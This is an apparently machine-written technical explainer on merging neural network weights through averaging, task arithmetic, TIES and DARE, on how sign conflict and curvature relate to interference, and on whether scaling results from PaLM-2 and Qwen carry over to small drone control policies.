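# Whether results on merging large pretrained models carry over to small control networks

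## Merging networks by combining weights, and the question about small controllers

Model merging means combining the weights of several trained neural networks into one network, without training it on all their tasks together. The weights are the numbers that determine what a network computes. Training adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss, a score that is high when the network's outputs are bad. Two networks with the same architecture (the same layers, widths and connections) have the same number of weights in the same positions, so we can average the two sets of weights, or subtract one from the other, position by position.

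Combining the weights of several networks is not guaranteed to produce a working network. With large language models it often does, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) counts merging among the mainstream techniques for developing them. Merging is appealing largely because the merged network takes no more computing resources to run than one of the original networks, whereas an ensemble runs all of its networks and combines their outputs. Researchers know far less about merging the small networks that keep a drone level or move a robot arm, and it is unclear how much of the experience with language models carries over to them.

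Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, they start from random weights and train the network on a large, general body of text. In fine-tuning, they train the pretrained network further on something narrower, such as summarizing articles or solving mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on fixed example outputs is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, so a single pretrained network can have many fine-tuned versions. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports finding 427 compatible versions of one language model, T5-base, in a public repository. The network that all the versions start from is called the base model, and each copy trained further on one task is called an expert. A base model can itself already be fine-tuned. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*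 (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) uses some experts made from Google's PaLM-2 and others made from a version of PaLM-2 that the researchers had first tuned to follow instructions.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a network without example outputs. The network, called a policy, receives an observation, outputs an action and gets a numerical reward. Over many trials, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. Language model developers use RL as a late training stage, after pretraining. Robot policies have more often started from scratch, with random weights.

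### The merging formulas

Write $\theta_0$ for the list of all the base model's weights and $\theta_t$ for the weights of the expert on task $t$. Ilharco and colleagues defined the task vector as the difference

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0 .$$

A task vector has one entry per weight, which records how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved that weight. Adding the whole task vector back to the base model reproduces the fine-tuned expert. Ilharco and colleagues also tried subtraction. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on toxic comments, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. They also added together task vectors for image-recognition tasks and applied them to the pretrained image model CLIP. Networks that merged two tasks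 kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate experts, and the best network that merged all eight tasks kept 91.2%. They presented this arithmetic on weights as a way to steer a network's behaviour.

The simplest merging rule takes the mean of $n$ experts:

$$\theta_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \theta_t .$$

The base model does not appear in this formula, though if the experts share one, the result equals the base plus the mean of their task vectors. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors up and multiplies the sum by a scaling number $\lambda$:

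$$\theta_m = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{n} \tau_t .$$

Averaging is thus the special case $\lambda = 1/n$. Practitioners normally choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-out data.

Both rules suffer from interference, the loss of performance on one task caused by adding the weight changes learned for another. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, traced it to two sources. First, a weight may matter a lot to one expert and hardly at all to the rest, whose small incidental changes then dilute the important change. Second, two experts may have moved the same weight in opposite directions, which is called a sign conflict. *Merging Decision Transformers* (2023), on combining networks trained for separate robot control tasks, also warns of interference when the robots have different bodies.

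The TIES rule (the letters stand for trim, elect sign and merge) treats the two sources in turn. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest entries by absolute size and setting the others to zero. Call the trimmed vector $\hat\tau_t$. For each weight $p$ it then elects a sign, the direction in which the experts' combined movement is greater, and averages only the entries that have that sign:

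$$\gamma^p = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_t \hat\tau_t^{\,p}\Big), \qquad \tau_m^{\,p} = \frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{t \in A^p} \hat\tau_t^{\,p}, \qquad \theta_m = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\tau_m .$$

Here $A^p$ is the set of experts whose trimmed change to weight $p$ has the elected sign $\gamma^p$. When no held-out data is available, Yadav and colleagues recommend keeping the top 20% of entries and setting $\lambda = 1$. In their tests, an expert performed about as well after the other 80% of its changes were removed.

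DARE, short for "drop and rescale", is a treatment that task vectors undergo before a merge. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry to zero at random with probability $p$ (here a rate, no longer the index of a weight) and enlarge the survivors to compensate:

$$\hat\tau_t = \frac{(1 - m_t)\odot \tau_t}{1-p}, \qquad m_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p),$$

where $m_t$ is a random list of zeros and ones, drawn separately for every weight, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Their argument for why this does so little harm is short. Most of a language model's layers compute weighted sums of their inputs. If a fraction $p$ of the changes disappears and the rest grow by $1/(1-p)$, the expected value of each sum stays where it was. That is a statement about the average over many random draws, and any one draw can land some way off. After the dropping,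 task arithmetic or TIES does the actual combining.

### An example with four weights

In this example, two experts share a base model with four weights. The trimming step keeps three of the four entries, because keeping the top 20% would leave less than one.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector of expert A | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Task vector of expert B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
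| **Change after averaging** | **+0.35** | **+0.05** | **−0.5** | **+0.4** |
| A after trimming | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − | + |
| **Change after TIES ($\lambda = 1$)** | **+0.8** | **+0.5** | **−0.5** | **+0.7** |

The experts' changes to weight 3 agree, and both rules give −0.5. At weight 1, expert B's change is probably incidental, but averaging it with A's +0.8 gives less than half of A's value. TIES trims B's entry and keeps A's in full. The same happens at weight 4 with the experts' roles reversed.

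The experts' changes have opposite signs at weight 2. A raised the weight by 0.5 and B lowered it by 0.4, so averaging gives a change of +0.05, which leaves the weight near its base value and preserves neither expert's change. TIES chooses the positive sign because 0.5 is larger than 0.4, and it restores A's change in full. This puts the weight 0.9 away from B's trained value, compared with 0.45 under averaging. Favouring the larger change is sensible if large changes are the important ones and B can manage without that weight.

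DARE with $p = 0.5$ might drop A's second and fourth entries, which would turn A's task vector into (+1.6, 0, −1.2, 0). That would remove the conflict at weight 2 by chance, but another draw could keep A's second entry and double it. Real entries are also far smaller than these. Yu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning typically moves a language model's weights by less than 0.002.

### What a small controller looks like

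From here on, "small controller" means a policy network of roughly a thousand to a few million weights, usually trained from scratch on one control task. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) trained a typical one to steer a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone with four rotors. Its input is 17 numbers: the drone's position error (3), orientation error (4), linear and angular velocity (3 each) and the controller's last command (4). It has two hidden layers of 64 units each and four outputs, one speed for each motor. Counting the constant each unit adds to its sum, the network has 1,152 + 4,160 + 260 = 5,572 weights.

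The reward in that experiment gives the drone a small fixed amount for every step the trial continues and more for being close to the target, level and slow. It subtracts a penalty for abrupt changes of command. Training took 6 million time steps in a simulator. Lagos Suarez and colleagues also changed the reward and the conditions that end a trial early to produce an "acrobatic" policy that settles quickly and an "inspection" policy that settles gently. Both have the same layers as the first policy. Averaging their weights is appealing because it might produce a policy in between.

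Networks of this size are the norm for this task. *HyperPPO* (2023), on finding small policies for robots, lists earlier quadrotor controllers with two hidden layers of 64, 128 or 250 units, and one for drone swarms with layers of 16 and 8. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used only 2,084 weights for a policy that flew ten different real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. They trained 1,000 separate "teacher" policies by RL, one for each simulated quadrotor, and then combined them by training the small network to imitate them all, not by merging their weights.

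The largest PaLM-2 model that Yadav and colleagues merged has 64 billion weights, about eleven million times as many as the Crazyflie controller. Its input and output are both text, whereas the controller's input is 17 sensor readings. The PaLM-2 model also has far more layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks for RL tasks like the drone's, where the input is a short list of measurements, typically have two to five layers, compared with hundreds in Meta's language model Llama 3.

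### Two differences at once

The PaLM-2 experts differ from most small controllers in starting point as well as size. The experts all started from the same trained network, whereas most small controllers were trained from scratch. Sorting networks by size and starting point gives four categories.

| | Trained from scratch | Trained further from a shared pretrained base |
|---|---|---|
| **Small network** | Most RL controllers for drones and robots | Compact robot models fine-tuned for several tasks |
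| **Large network** | Rare: unusually big RL networks, or language models pretrained separately | Experts made from language and image models |

The well-known successes, including the results with CLIP, T5 and PaLM-2, are in the lower right cell, while most RL controllers are in the upper left. If someone averages two drone policies and the resulting policy crashes, there are at least two possible explanations. Comparing the result with PaLM-2 cannot separate them because both conditions differ.

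One explanation is size. A network with many more weights than its training task needs is overparameterized, and may have room for two sets of changes where a network of 5,572 weights does not. Yadav and colleagues found that larger models merge more easily. The other explanation is that the small networks lack a shared pretrained base, which Song and Zheng call the most important single factor in whether language models can be merged. Without one, averaging is hindered by permutation symmetry, meaning that reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The Crazyflie controller has $(64!)^2$ equivalent orderings, a 179-digit number, and nothing makes two separate training runs arrive at the same one. *Renaissance Robot* (2022) gives this lack of alignment as the reason plain averaging of independently trained policies is ineffective.

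One measure of such failures is the loss barrier, which is how far the loss along the straight line between two networks' weights rises above a linear interpolation of the losses at the ends. If there is hardly any barrier, every network on the line performs about as well as the two at the ends, and the pair has linear mode connectivity. The average of the two networks is the midpoint of this line, so it works too.

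Without a shared base, some of the formulas also don't apply. A task vector is the difference between a network's trained weights and a common starting point, so two policies that began from different random weights have no task vectors in this sense. Of the rules above, they can only be merged by plain averaging. The subtraction would be possible if the policies started from the same random weights. Eschmann and colleagues used the same random seed for all 1,000 of their teachers, which presumably gave them identical initial weights. But the difference between one of those teachers and its initial weights contains everything it learned about flying, whereas a language expert's task vector contains only a late adjustment to a network that already worked.

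Separating the two explanations requires cases where only size or only starting point changes. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (Seo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of small networks with a shared pretrained base. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned a compact model for robots that move through crowds, once to predict where pedestrians will go and once to plan the robot's own path. On recordings of real scenes, the planning expert had an average path error of 0.40. Merging the two experts by task arithmetic raised that to 0.94, slightly worse than the 0.89 of the expert fine-tuned only for prediction, so a shared base was evidently not enough. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of weights, which forces the two tasks to compete for the same ones, but prediction and planning might also merge poorly at any size.

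The cell for large networks trained from scratch is the emptiest. Wang and colleagues trained RL policies up to 1,024 layers deep from random weights, and one of their wider networks has about 35 million weights. That is far more than a drone controller has, but less than a thousandth of the number in the 64-billion-weight PaLM-2.

The grid leaves out a third difference, the training method. Most of the best-known experts learned from fixed examples and most controllers learned from reward, but language-model experts can also be trained with RL. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to train two experts from Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion weights, on easier and harder tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark for software agents. The merged network completed tasks about as well as one trained by RL on both sets together.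 These experts are RL policies, like the drone controller, but they belong in the lower right cell with the other language models.

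## How conflict between task updates is measured

Papers on merging use the word "conflict" for several measurements. It can mean the share of weights that two task vectors change in opposite directions, or a low cosine between the task vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. "Conflict" can also mean the performance that a task loses in the merged network, and only this loss is interference. The first two measurements take little compute because they need no test data, and researchers use them to explain or predict interference.

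The two experts in the four-weight example had the task vectors (+0.8, +0.5, −0.6, +0.1) and (−0.1, −0.4, −0.4, +0.7). Their signs differ at weights 1 and 2, so the sign conflict is 50%. The cosine is

$$\cos(\tau_A,\tau_B)=\frac{\tau_A\cdot\tau_B}{\|\tau_A\|\,\|\tau_B\|}=\frac{0.03}{1.12\times 0.91}\approx 0.03,$$

which means the vectors are almost at right angles. These eight numbers don't determine the lost performance, which also depends on how each task's loss responds to changes in the weights. *CAT Merging* (2025) defines conflict as the rise in one task's loss when another task's vector is added. In *Task Arithmetic in Trust Region* (2025), it is the change in one task's performance when another expert joins the merge. With two experts and $\lambda = 1$ the definitions coincide.

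For policies without a common starting point, and so without task vectors, lost performance is the only one of these measurements available.

### Sign counts in the TIES paper

A tiny change in the opposite direction probably shouldn't count as a conflict. Song and Zheng count one only when both changes exceed a threshold. In the TIES paper, Yadav and colleagues trimmed the task vectors for eleven tasks to their largest 20% of entries before counting. Some weights conflicted even with two tasks, and the share rose as they added more, up to all eleven. They also varied how much of each task vector they kept for ten public fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. Keeping more entries produced more conflict, up to almost 80% of the weights.

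Random vectors would show both of these increases. Suppose $n$ vectors each keep a random fraction $k$ of their entries, with random signs. The expected share of weights with at least one positive and one negative entry is

$$1-2\left(1-\tfrac{k}{2}\right)^n+(1-k)^n .$$

| Number of random vectors | Conflict when each keeps 20% | Conflict when each keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 50% |
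| 5 | 15% | 94% |
| 10 | 41% | 99.8% |

So a count that rises with the number of experts is not by itself evidence that their tasks are incompatible. The BERT figure is below the 99.8% for ten random vectors, so either the checkpoints moved in partly similar directions or many of their weights did not change. Unchanged weights can be common. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) found that fine-tuning left 16% of one model's weights unchanged because the model's low-precision number format had rounded small changes away.

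Yadav and colleagues also compared BERT checkpoints fine-tuned on the same task, ten for each of three language tests. Their updates had conflicting signs about as often as those of checkpoints from different tasks. They suspect that the models are so overparameterized that separate runs can reach the same performance by moving the same weights in different directions. If so, many sign conflicts arise by chance during training rather than from differences between tasks.

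Signs matter for the weights a task relies on. Yadav and colleagues tested this on eleven experts made with (IA)³, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of numbers that rescale the signals inside a fixed network. They reversed the signs of randomly chosen changes among the largest 20% or 30% in each expert, and performance fell steadily as they reversed more. Reversing the signs of the remaining, smaller changes had little effect. In another test, they replaced the signs TIES elects with those from a network trained on all eleven tasks together. This raised the merged network's average score from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained network's 73.1.

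These experiments are good evidence for choosing signs carefully, but they don't show that the number of conflicts predicts how much performance a merge will lose. Yadav and colleagues' merges of the ten BERT checkpoints for RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, suggest that it doesn't. Plain averaging scored 59.9 and task arithmetic scored 71.8, although the signs and cosines were the same for both rules, which differ only in $\lambda$. TIES scored 72.2.

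### The chance baseline

For two Gaussian vectors with cosine $c$, meaning vectors whose paired entries follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation $c$, the expected share of weights with the same sign is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(c)}{\pi}.$$

The expected share of weights in conflict equals the angle between the vectors divided by 180°. Unrelated vectors are at about 90°, so they conflict on about half their weights. This share doesn't depend on the number of weights. Two unrelated task vectors for the 5,572-weight Crazyflie controller would conflict on about 50% of the weights, give or take a percentage point, and two for the 64-billion-weight PaLM-2 would also conflict on 50%. A count near half therefore doesn't show which model would merge better.

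The formula also means that, for Gaussian vectors, the sign count contains no information beyond the cosine. Real task vectors are only roughly Gaussian. Song and Zheng describe the vectors' entries as heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

Khan and colleagues applied this baseline to a 421-million-weight model that reads text and answers multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned a general version and several specialists from the same released weights, then subtracted the general version from each specialist to get that specialist's vector. Among the weights that both specialists in a pair had changed, an average of 66.5% agreed in sign. The formula predicts 65.0% from each pair's own cosine, which averaged 0.45, so agreement above 50% is little evidence here of cooperation between the skills.

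Most of that cosine comes from the subtraction. The general version contains random variation from its training run, and subtracting it puts the same variation into every specialist's vector. Khan and colleagues checked this by training two more general versions with different random seeds and subtracting the original general version from both. The cosine between the resulting vectors was 0.50, although neither version had any special skill. They then repeated one specialist's training recipe with other seeds and subtracted a different general version each time. The cosine between those vectors was 0.04. They estimate that the recipe accounts for about 3% of a specialist vector's squared length and the rest is noise from the training run.

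Among weights where both changes were in the largest 20%, the two changes agreed 88.4% of the time. Two Gaussian vectors with a cosine of 0.45 would agree on about 96% of entries that large, so this isn't evidence of cooperation either.

A shared training path can also inflate the cosine. *ACLArena* (2026) reports on a model trained by RL on four domains in sequence. Measured from the base model, the vector for search had a cosine of about 0.57 with the vectors for the two later domains, which include everything the model had learned by the end of the search stage. When the researchers isolated the change made in each stage, every cosine was between -0.004 and 0.004. By the formula, such vectors would conflict on between 49.9% and 50.1% of their weights. That needn't make them hard to merge. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that experts trained by RL lose less in a merge than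 experts trained by SFT.

### Why the harm depends on curvature

A standard approximation from calculus shows what these measurements leave out. Write $L_A$ for task A's loss and start at expert A's own weights, $\theta_A=\theta_0+\tau_A$. If we add expert B's whole task vector, A's loss changes by approximately

$$L_A(\theta_A+\tau_B)-L_A(\theta_A)\approx \nabla L_A(\theta_A)^\top\tau_B+\tfrac12\,\tau_B^\top H_A\,\tau_B .$$

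Here $\nabla L_A$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each direction, and $H_A$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around $\theta_A$. If training has brought A close to a minimum, the slope there is nearly zero and the first term is small. That leaves

$$\text{harm to A}\approx\tfrac12\,\|\tau_B\|^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of A's loss along the direction of B's task vector. A long move in a flat direction can be harmless, while a short move in a steeply curved direction can ruin the expert.

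The signs of A's task vector don't appear in this expression. Reversing the sign of every entry of $\tau_B$ would turn every sign conflict into an agreement but leave the estimated harm unchanged.

In the four-weight example, suppose that A's loss has a curvature of 1 along every weight and that the weights don't interact. Adding B's vector then raises A's loss by $\tfrac12(0.01+0.16+0.16+0.49)=0.41$. If the curvature is instead 1 along weight 1, 0.1 along weights 2 and 3, and zero along weight 4, the rise is $\tfrac12(0.01+0.016+0.016)=0.021$, about a twentieth as large. In both cases, the sign conflict is 50% and the cosine is 0.03.

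Signs come back into it when $\lambda$ is below 1, because the merge then also removes part of A's own change. With two experts, the merged network differs from expert A by $(\lambda-1)\tau_A+\lambda\tau_B$, and A's loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12(1-\lambda)^2\,\tau_A^\top H_A\tau_A+\tfrac12\lambda^2\,\tau_B^\top H_A\tau_B-\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\tau_A^\top H_A\tau_B .$$

If the weights don't interact and $h_p$ is the curvature along weight $p$, the last term is $-\lambda(1-\lambda)\sum_p h_p\,\tau_A^p\tau_B^p$. Opposite signs at a weight make this term more harmful, in proportion to the curvature and to the size of both changes. A conflict at a weight where $h_p$ is zero does not harm A, but it counts as much in a raw sign count as a conflict at a weight A depends on.

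Two papers appear to disagree about whether a high cosine similarity between task vectors helps merging. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the intuition that task vectors pointing in similar directions may interfere less. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) concludes that greater similarity is harmful when adding task vectors. Both can be right, depending on how the vectors are combined. When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, similarity helps preserve expert A's own change. When we add several complete task vectors, expert A is perturbed by the sum of all the others, which is longer if they point the same way.

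Scale made a large difference with Khan and colleagues' specialists. Adding all four vectors at full strength kept 42% of the specialists' gains on average and cut general accuracy by 9.0 percentage points. Adding them at half strength kept 75% of the gains with no measurable loss of general accuracy. With an average cosine of 0.45, four vectors of equal length add up to about 3.1 times the length of one, compared with twice the length if they were at right angles.

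The approximation is only reliable for small moves from a point near a minimum. It may be less reliable for a controller trained by RL, because training can stop well short of a minimum and performance can fall suddenly when the drone crashes. It still shows that sign conflict and interference can change separately. Yadav and colleagues found in their scaling study that larger models merge with less loss. This could happen even if their task vectors still conflicted on half the weights, because larger models might have shorter task vectors, or flatter losses along one another's vectors.

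### Gradient conflict in larger vision models

Researchers have measured a related kind of conflict at several model sizes, but during joint training, when a network learns several tasks at once and gets a gradient from each. A small step of size $\alpha$ against task $i$'s gradient $g_i$ changes the loss on task $j$ by about $-\alpha\,g_i\cdot g_j$. Gradient conflict occurs when the cosine between the two gradients is negative, because this change is then positive and a step that helps one task hurts the other.

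In *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured how often the gradients of different tasks conflicted in three sizes of Swin, a family of pretrained vision models. They trained each model on photographs of indoor scenes to label the objects, estimate their distance and work out which way each surface faces.

| Model | Gradient conflict | Labelling score (higher is better) | Distance error | Surface angle error |
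|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Tiny | 37.42% | 55.22 | 0.3746 | 27.47° |
| Swin Base | 40.34% | 59.60 | 0.3419 | 25.88° |
| Swin Large | 41.84% | 61.34 | 0.3321 | 25.09° |

Conflict increased with model size, and so did performance on all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger models' capacity and pretrained knowledge outweighed the extra conflict. The increase also looks less serious when compared with chance. Unrelated gradients would conflict half the time, and even the largest Swin model's tasks conflicted slightly less often than that. The table doesn't compare each model with single-task versions of itself, so we can't tell whether the larger models lost less by learning the tasks together or were simply better at everything.

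Their comparison of training methods on another vision model, SAM, gives more reason to doubt that the conflict rate measures harm. Ordinary joint training had a conflict rate of 31.89% and performed 6.8% worse on average than separate single-task models. CAGrad, which changes how the network combines the gradients, had a higher conflict rate, 34.26%, but performed 1.8% better than the separate models. However, training only a selected part of the network lowered the conflict rate and also improved performance with nearly every method they tried on SAM.

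These results apply only loosely to merging. Gradient conflict concerns one small training step, which later steps can correct. Merging applies the full task updates at once, with no further training to correct the result.

### Do conflict measurements predict outcomes?

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-off?*, tested directly whether gradient conflict predicts performance. They trained small networks, with 3.2 million weights in the main experiment, on two artificial tasks: drawing a grid of coloured cells from a description and answering questions about a grid. They trained 63 networks, varying the method for combining gradients, the mix of data and the random seed, and compared conflict early in training with the final score averaged over both tasks.

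None of the overall measures of gradient direction had both a correlation of at least 0.3 with the final score and a confidence interval that excluded zero. One training method had zero accuracy at drawing, yet its conflict rate was 39%, close to the 42% of ordinary training. With 63 networks, the experiment could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.36, so it does not rule out a weaker relationship.

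Jiang and colleagues also removed the conflict during training by deleting some or all of the part of one task's gradient that lay along the other's. Deleting all of it changed the average score by only −0.002, far less than the variation between random seeds. But there was little conflict to remove, since the gradients had scored only 0.005 beforehand on a scale where directly opposed gradients would score 1. I would therefore not read the result as showing that severe conflict is harmless.

 

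Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest test on merging itself. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image-classification tasks, merged all 190 pairs of the resulting models with five rules, and calculated 28 measurements for each pair before merging, including the cosine between task vectors. No single measurement predicted the merged accuracy well enough. Weighted combinations did better, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.70 depending on the merging rule, accounting for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation. The best weights differed between rules, and some measurements raised the predicted accuracy under one rule and lowered it under another.

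Measures of how well the two experts' gradients matched were the most consistent predictors. This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, who studied the direction of gradients in joint training. Zhou and colleagues compared finished experts, and also took the size of the gradients into account. A gradient depends on the task's loss, so it contains some of the information that a sign count lacks.

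### Sign conflict and model size

There appears to be no controlled measurement of how sign conflict changes with model size; searches of arXiv found none. The TIES paper reports sign counts for more than one model, but the models differ in architecture and training as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. The Swin results isolate size fairly well, but they measure gradients during joint training.

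A useful experiment would fine-tune several sizes of one model family on the same tasks, count the sign conflicts between pairs of experts before any trimming, and compare each count with the arcsine baseline. It would also need to measure the length of the task vectors and the curvature of each task's loss along the other's vector. If the task vectors are nearly at right angles to each other at every model size, about half of their signs will conflict at every size, and any fall in interference must come from length, curvature or effects that the second-order approximation misses.

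## What happens to merging as pretrained models grow

The claim that larger models merge more easily rests mainly on the scaling study by Yadav and colleagues, who merged PaLM-2 models at sizes of 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. They measured lost performance directly instead of counting sign conflicts, and varied the quality of the base model as well as its size.

### The PaLM-2 experiments

At each size, Yadav and colleagues started from two base models, the pretrained PaLM-2 and an instruction-tuned version of it. They had made the second by training PaLM-2 further on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, after removing the tasks they would later use to train the experts. They fine-tuned eight experts from each base, one for each of eight kinds of language task, including summarization, sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions. They then merged two, four,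 six or eight experts from the same base by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, or DARE followed by TIES. With three random choices of tasks for each setting, this came to 384 merges across all sizes, though the three choices are identical when all eight experts are merged.

To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they divided each result by the expert's:

$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{\text{merged network's score on a task}}{\text{score of the expert trained on that task}} .$$

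A value of 1 means that the merged network does as well as the separate experts. These are the averages for task arithmetic:

| Base model and number of experts | 1B | 8B | 24B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 2 experts | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Plain, 8 experts | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Instruction-tuned, 2 experts | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned, 8 experts | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

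The score rises with model size in every row, but the choice of base model matters much more. At 8B, going from two experts to eight lowers the score from 0.68 to 0.42 with the plain base, but only from 0.95 to 0.88 with the instruction-tuned one. (The paper's main text gives the 8B figures as 0.66 to 0.39 and 0.91 to 0.86, but its full results list those numbers under 1B.) The smallest instruction-tuned model merges better than the largest plain one, which has 64 times as many weights, for all four merging methods and every number of experts.

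The trend with size is also less steady than it looks in the table. With the plain base and eight experts, most of the improvement comes between 24B and 64B. Simple averaging scored 0.26, 0.32 and 0.27 at the three smaller sizes, then 0.67 at 64B. TIES fell from 0.33 to 0.27 over the three smaller sizes, then rose to 0.56 at 64B. The evidence for a size effect in these merges therefore comes largely from the 64B model, which may differ from the others in more than size.

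Yadav and colleagues also tested the merged networks on kinds of task that none of the experts had trained on, here dividing each score by the base model's. The instruction-tuned 64B merge of eight experts scored 1.09, compared with 1.05 for a network trained on all eight kinds of task together. With the plain 64B base, joint training scored 1.72 and merging by task arithmetic scored 1.35. Merging can help a network with new tasks, but it beat joint training only when the base model was already good.

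### How much of the score comes from the base

The normalized score reflects both what the merge preserved from fine-tuning and what the base model could already do. Suppose an expert scores 80 on a task and its base scores 70. A merge that keeps 40% of the expert's improvement scores 74, for a normalized score of 0.93. If the base scores only 20, a merge that keeps the same 40% scores 44, for a normalized score of 0.55.

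Instruction tuning and larger size both give a base model this kind of head start, so some of the improvement in the table could be unrelated to interference. A fairer comparison would use the share of each expert's gain over the base model that survives merging, which is how Khan and colleagues scored their specialists. We can't calculate that share for Yadav and colleagues' results because their tables don't include the base models' scores on the experts' tasks.

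There is independent evidence that the base model's knowledge matters. *Will it Merge?* (2026) examined which answers to factual questions survive merging in Llama and Qwen language models. Answers survived more reliably when the base model had already given them a probability close to that of its top choice. This could mean that a good base model helps merging, but a simpler explanation is that less can be lost in a merge when the expert learned little that was new.

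### A scaling law for merged loss

In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to the cross-entropy loss of merged networks. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Lower is better, and zero would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

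They used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. At each size they fine-tuned nine experts with the same training settings: five on branches of mathematics, three on biology, physics and chemistry, and one on code. They merged every possible subset of experts for models up to 8B and a sample of subsets for larger ones, 10,866 merged models in all. Their formula for the average loss is

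$$\mathbb{E}[L\mid N,k]=\underbrace{L_*+B N^{-\beta}}_{\text{floor}}+\underbrace{\frac{A_0N^{-\gamma}}{k+b}}_{\text{tail}},$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of weights, $k$ is the number of experts in the merge, and the average runs over all choices of $k$ experts.

The first term, $L_*$, is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The second, $BN^{-\beta}$, is the extra loss from the model's limited size. For simple averaging, $\beta$ is between 0.27 and 0.47 depending on the domain. With $\beta=0.4$, doubling the model's size removes about a quarter of this extra loss. The sum of the two terms is the floor that the merged loss approaches as the number of experts grows.

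The tail is the distance above the floor. Its numerator, $A_0N^{-\gamma}$, scales that distance for a given model size, and $\gamma$ controls how fast the numerator shrinks as models grow. Because the numerator is divided by $k+b$, each additional expert lowers the tail by less than the one before. The constant $b$ adjusts the curve for the first few experts and is often close to zero.

Wang and colleagues derived the dependence on $k$ from the same kind of approximation that relates interference to curvature. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the experts' task vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance, which describes how they spread around that mean. An average of $k$ randomly chosen task vectors has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma/k$. Expanding the loss to second order around the base model gives

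$$\mathbb{E}[L\mid k]\approx L(\theta_0)+g^\top\mu+\tfrac12\mu^\top H\mu+\frac{1}{2k}\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian at the base, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The last term is the tail. It is large when the experts' task vectors differ along directions in which the loss curves steeply. This derivation explains the $1/k$ but not the powers of $N$, which come from fitting the measurements.

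Wang and colleagues found that adding experts lowers the loss, while Yadav and colleagues found in the PaLM-2 study that it usually lowered performance. These results are compatible because the two groups measured different things. Yadav and colleagues tested each merged network only on the tasks of the experts inside it and compared it with those experts. Wang and colleagues averaged over all subsets of experts, including those without the relevant one. When they tested single experts on algebra, for example, eight of the nine had trained on something else, whereas a merge of all nine always includes the algebra expert. The loss therefore falls partly because larger merges cover more domains. Their formula has no term for how far a merge falls short of the domain's own expert.

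### What "easier to merge" means in the formula

Wang and colleagues say larger models are easier to merge, meaning that they have lower loss at any fixed number of experts and need fewer experts to come within a chosen distance of the loss floor.

Their main figure for the first sense is the loss with all nine experts merged by averaging, which fell from 0.739 at 0.5B to 0.430 at 32B, a drop of 42%. But single experts, before any merging, already differed by almost as much:

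| | 0.5B | 32B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.816 | 0.493 | 0.323 |
| Nine experts | 0.739 | 0.430 | 0.309 |

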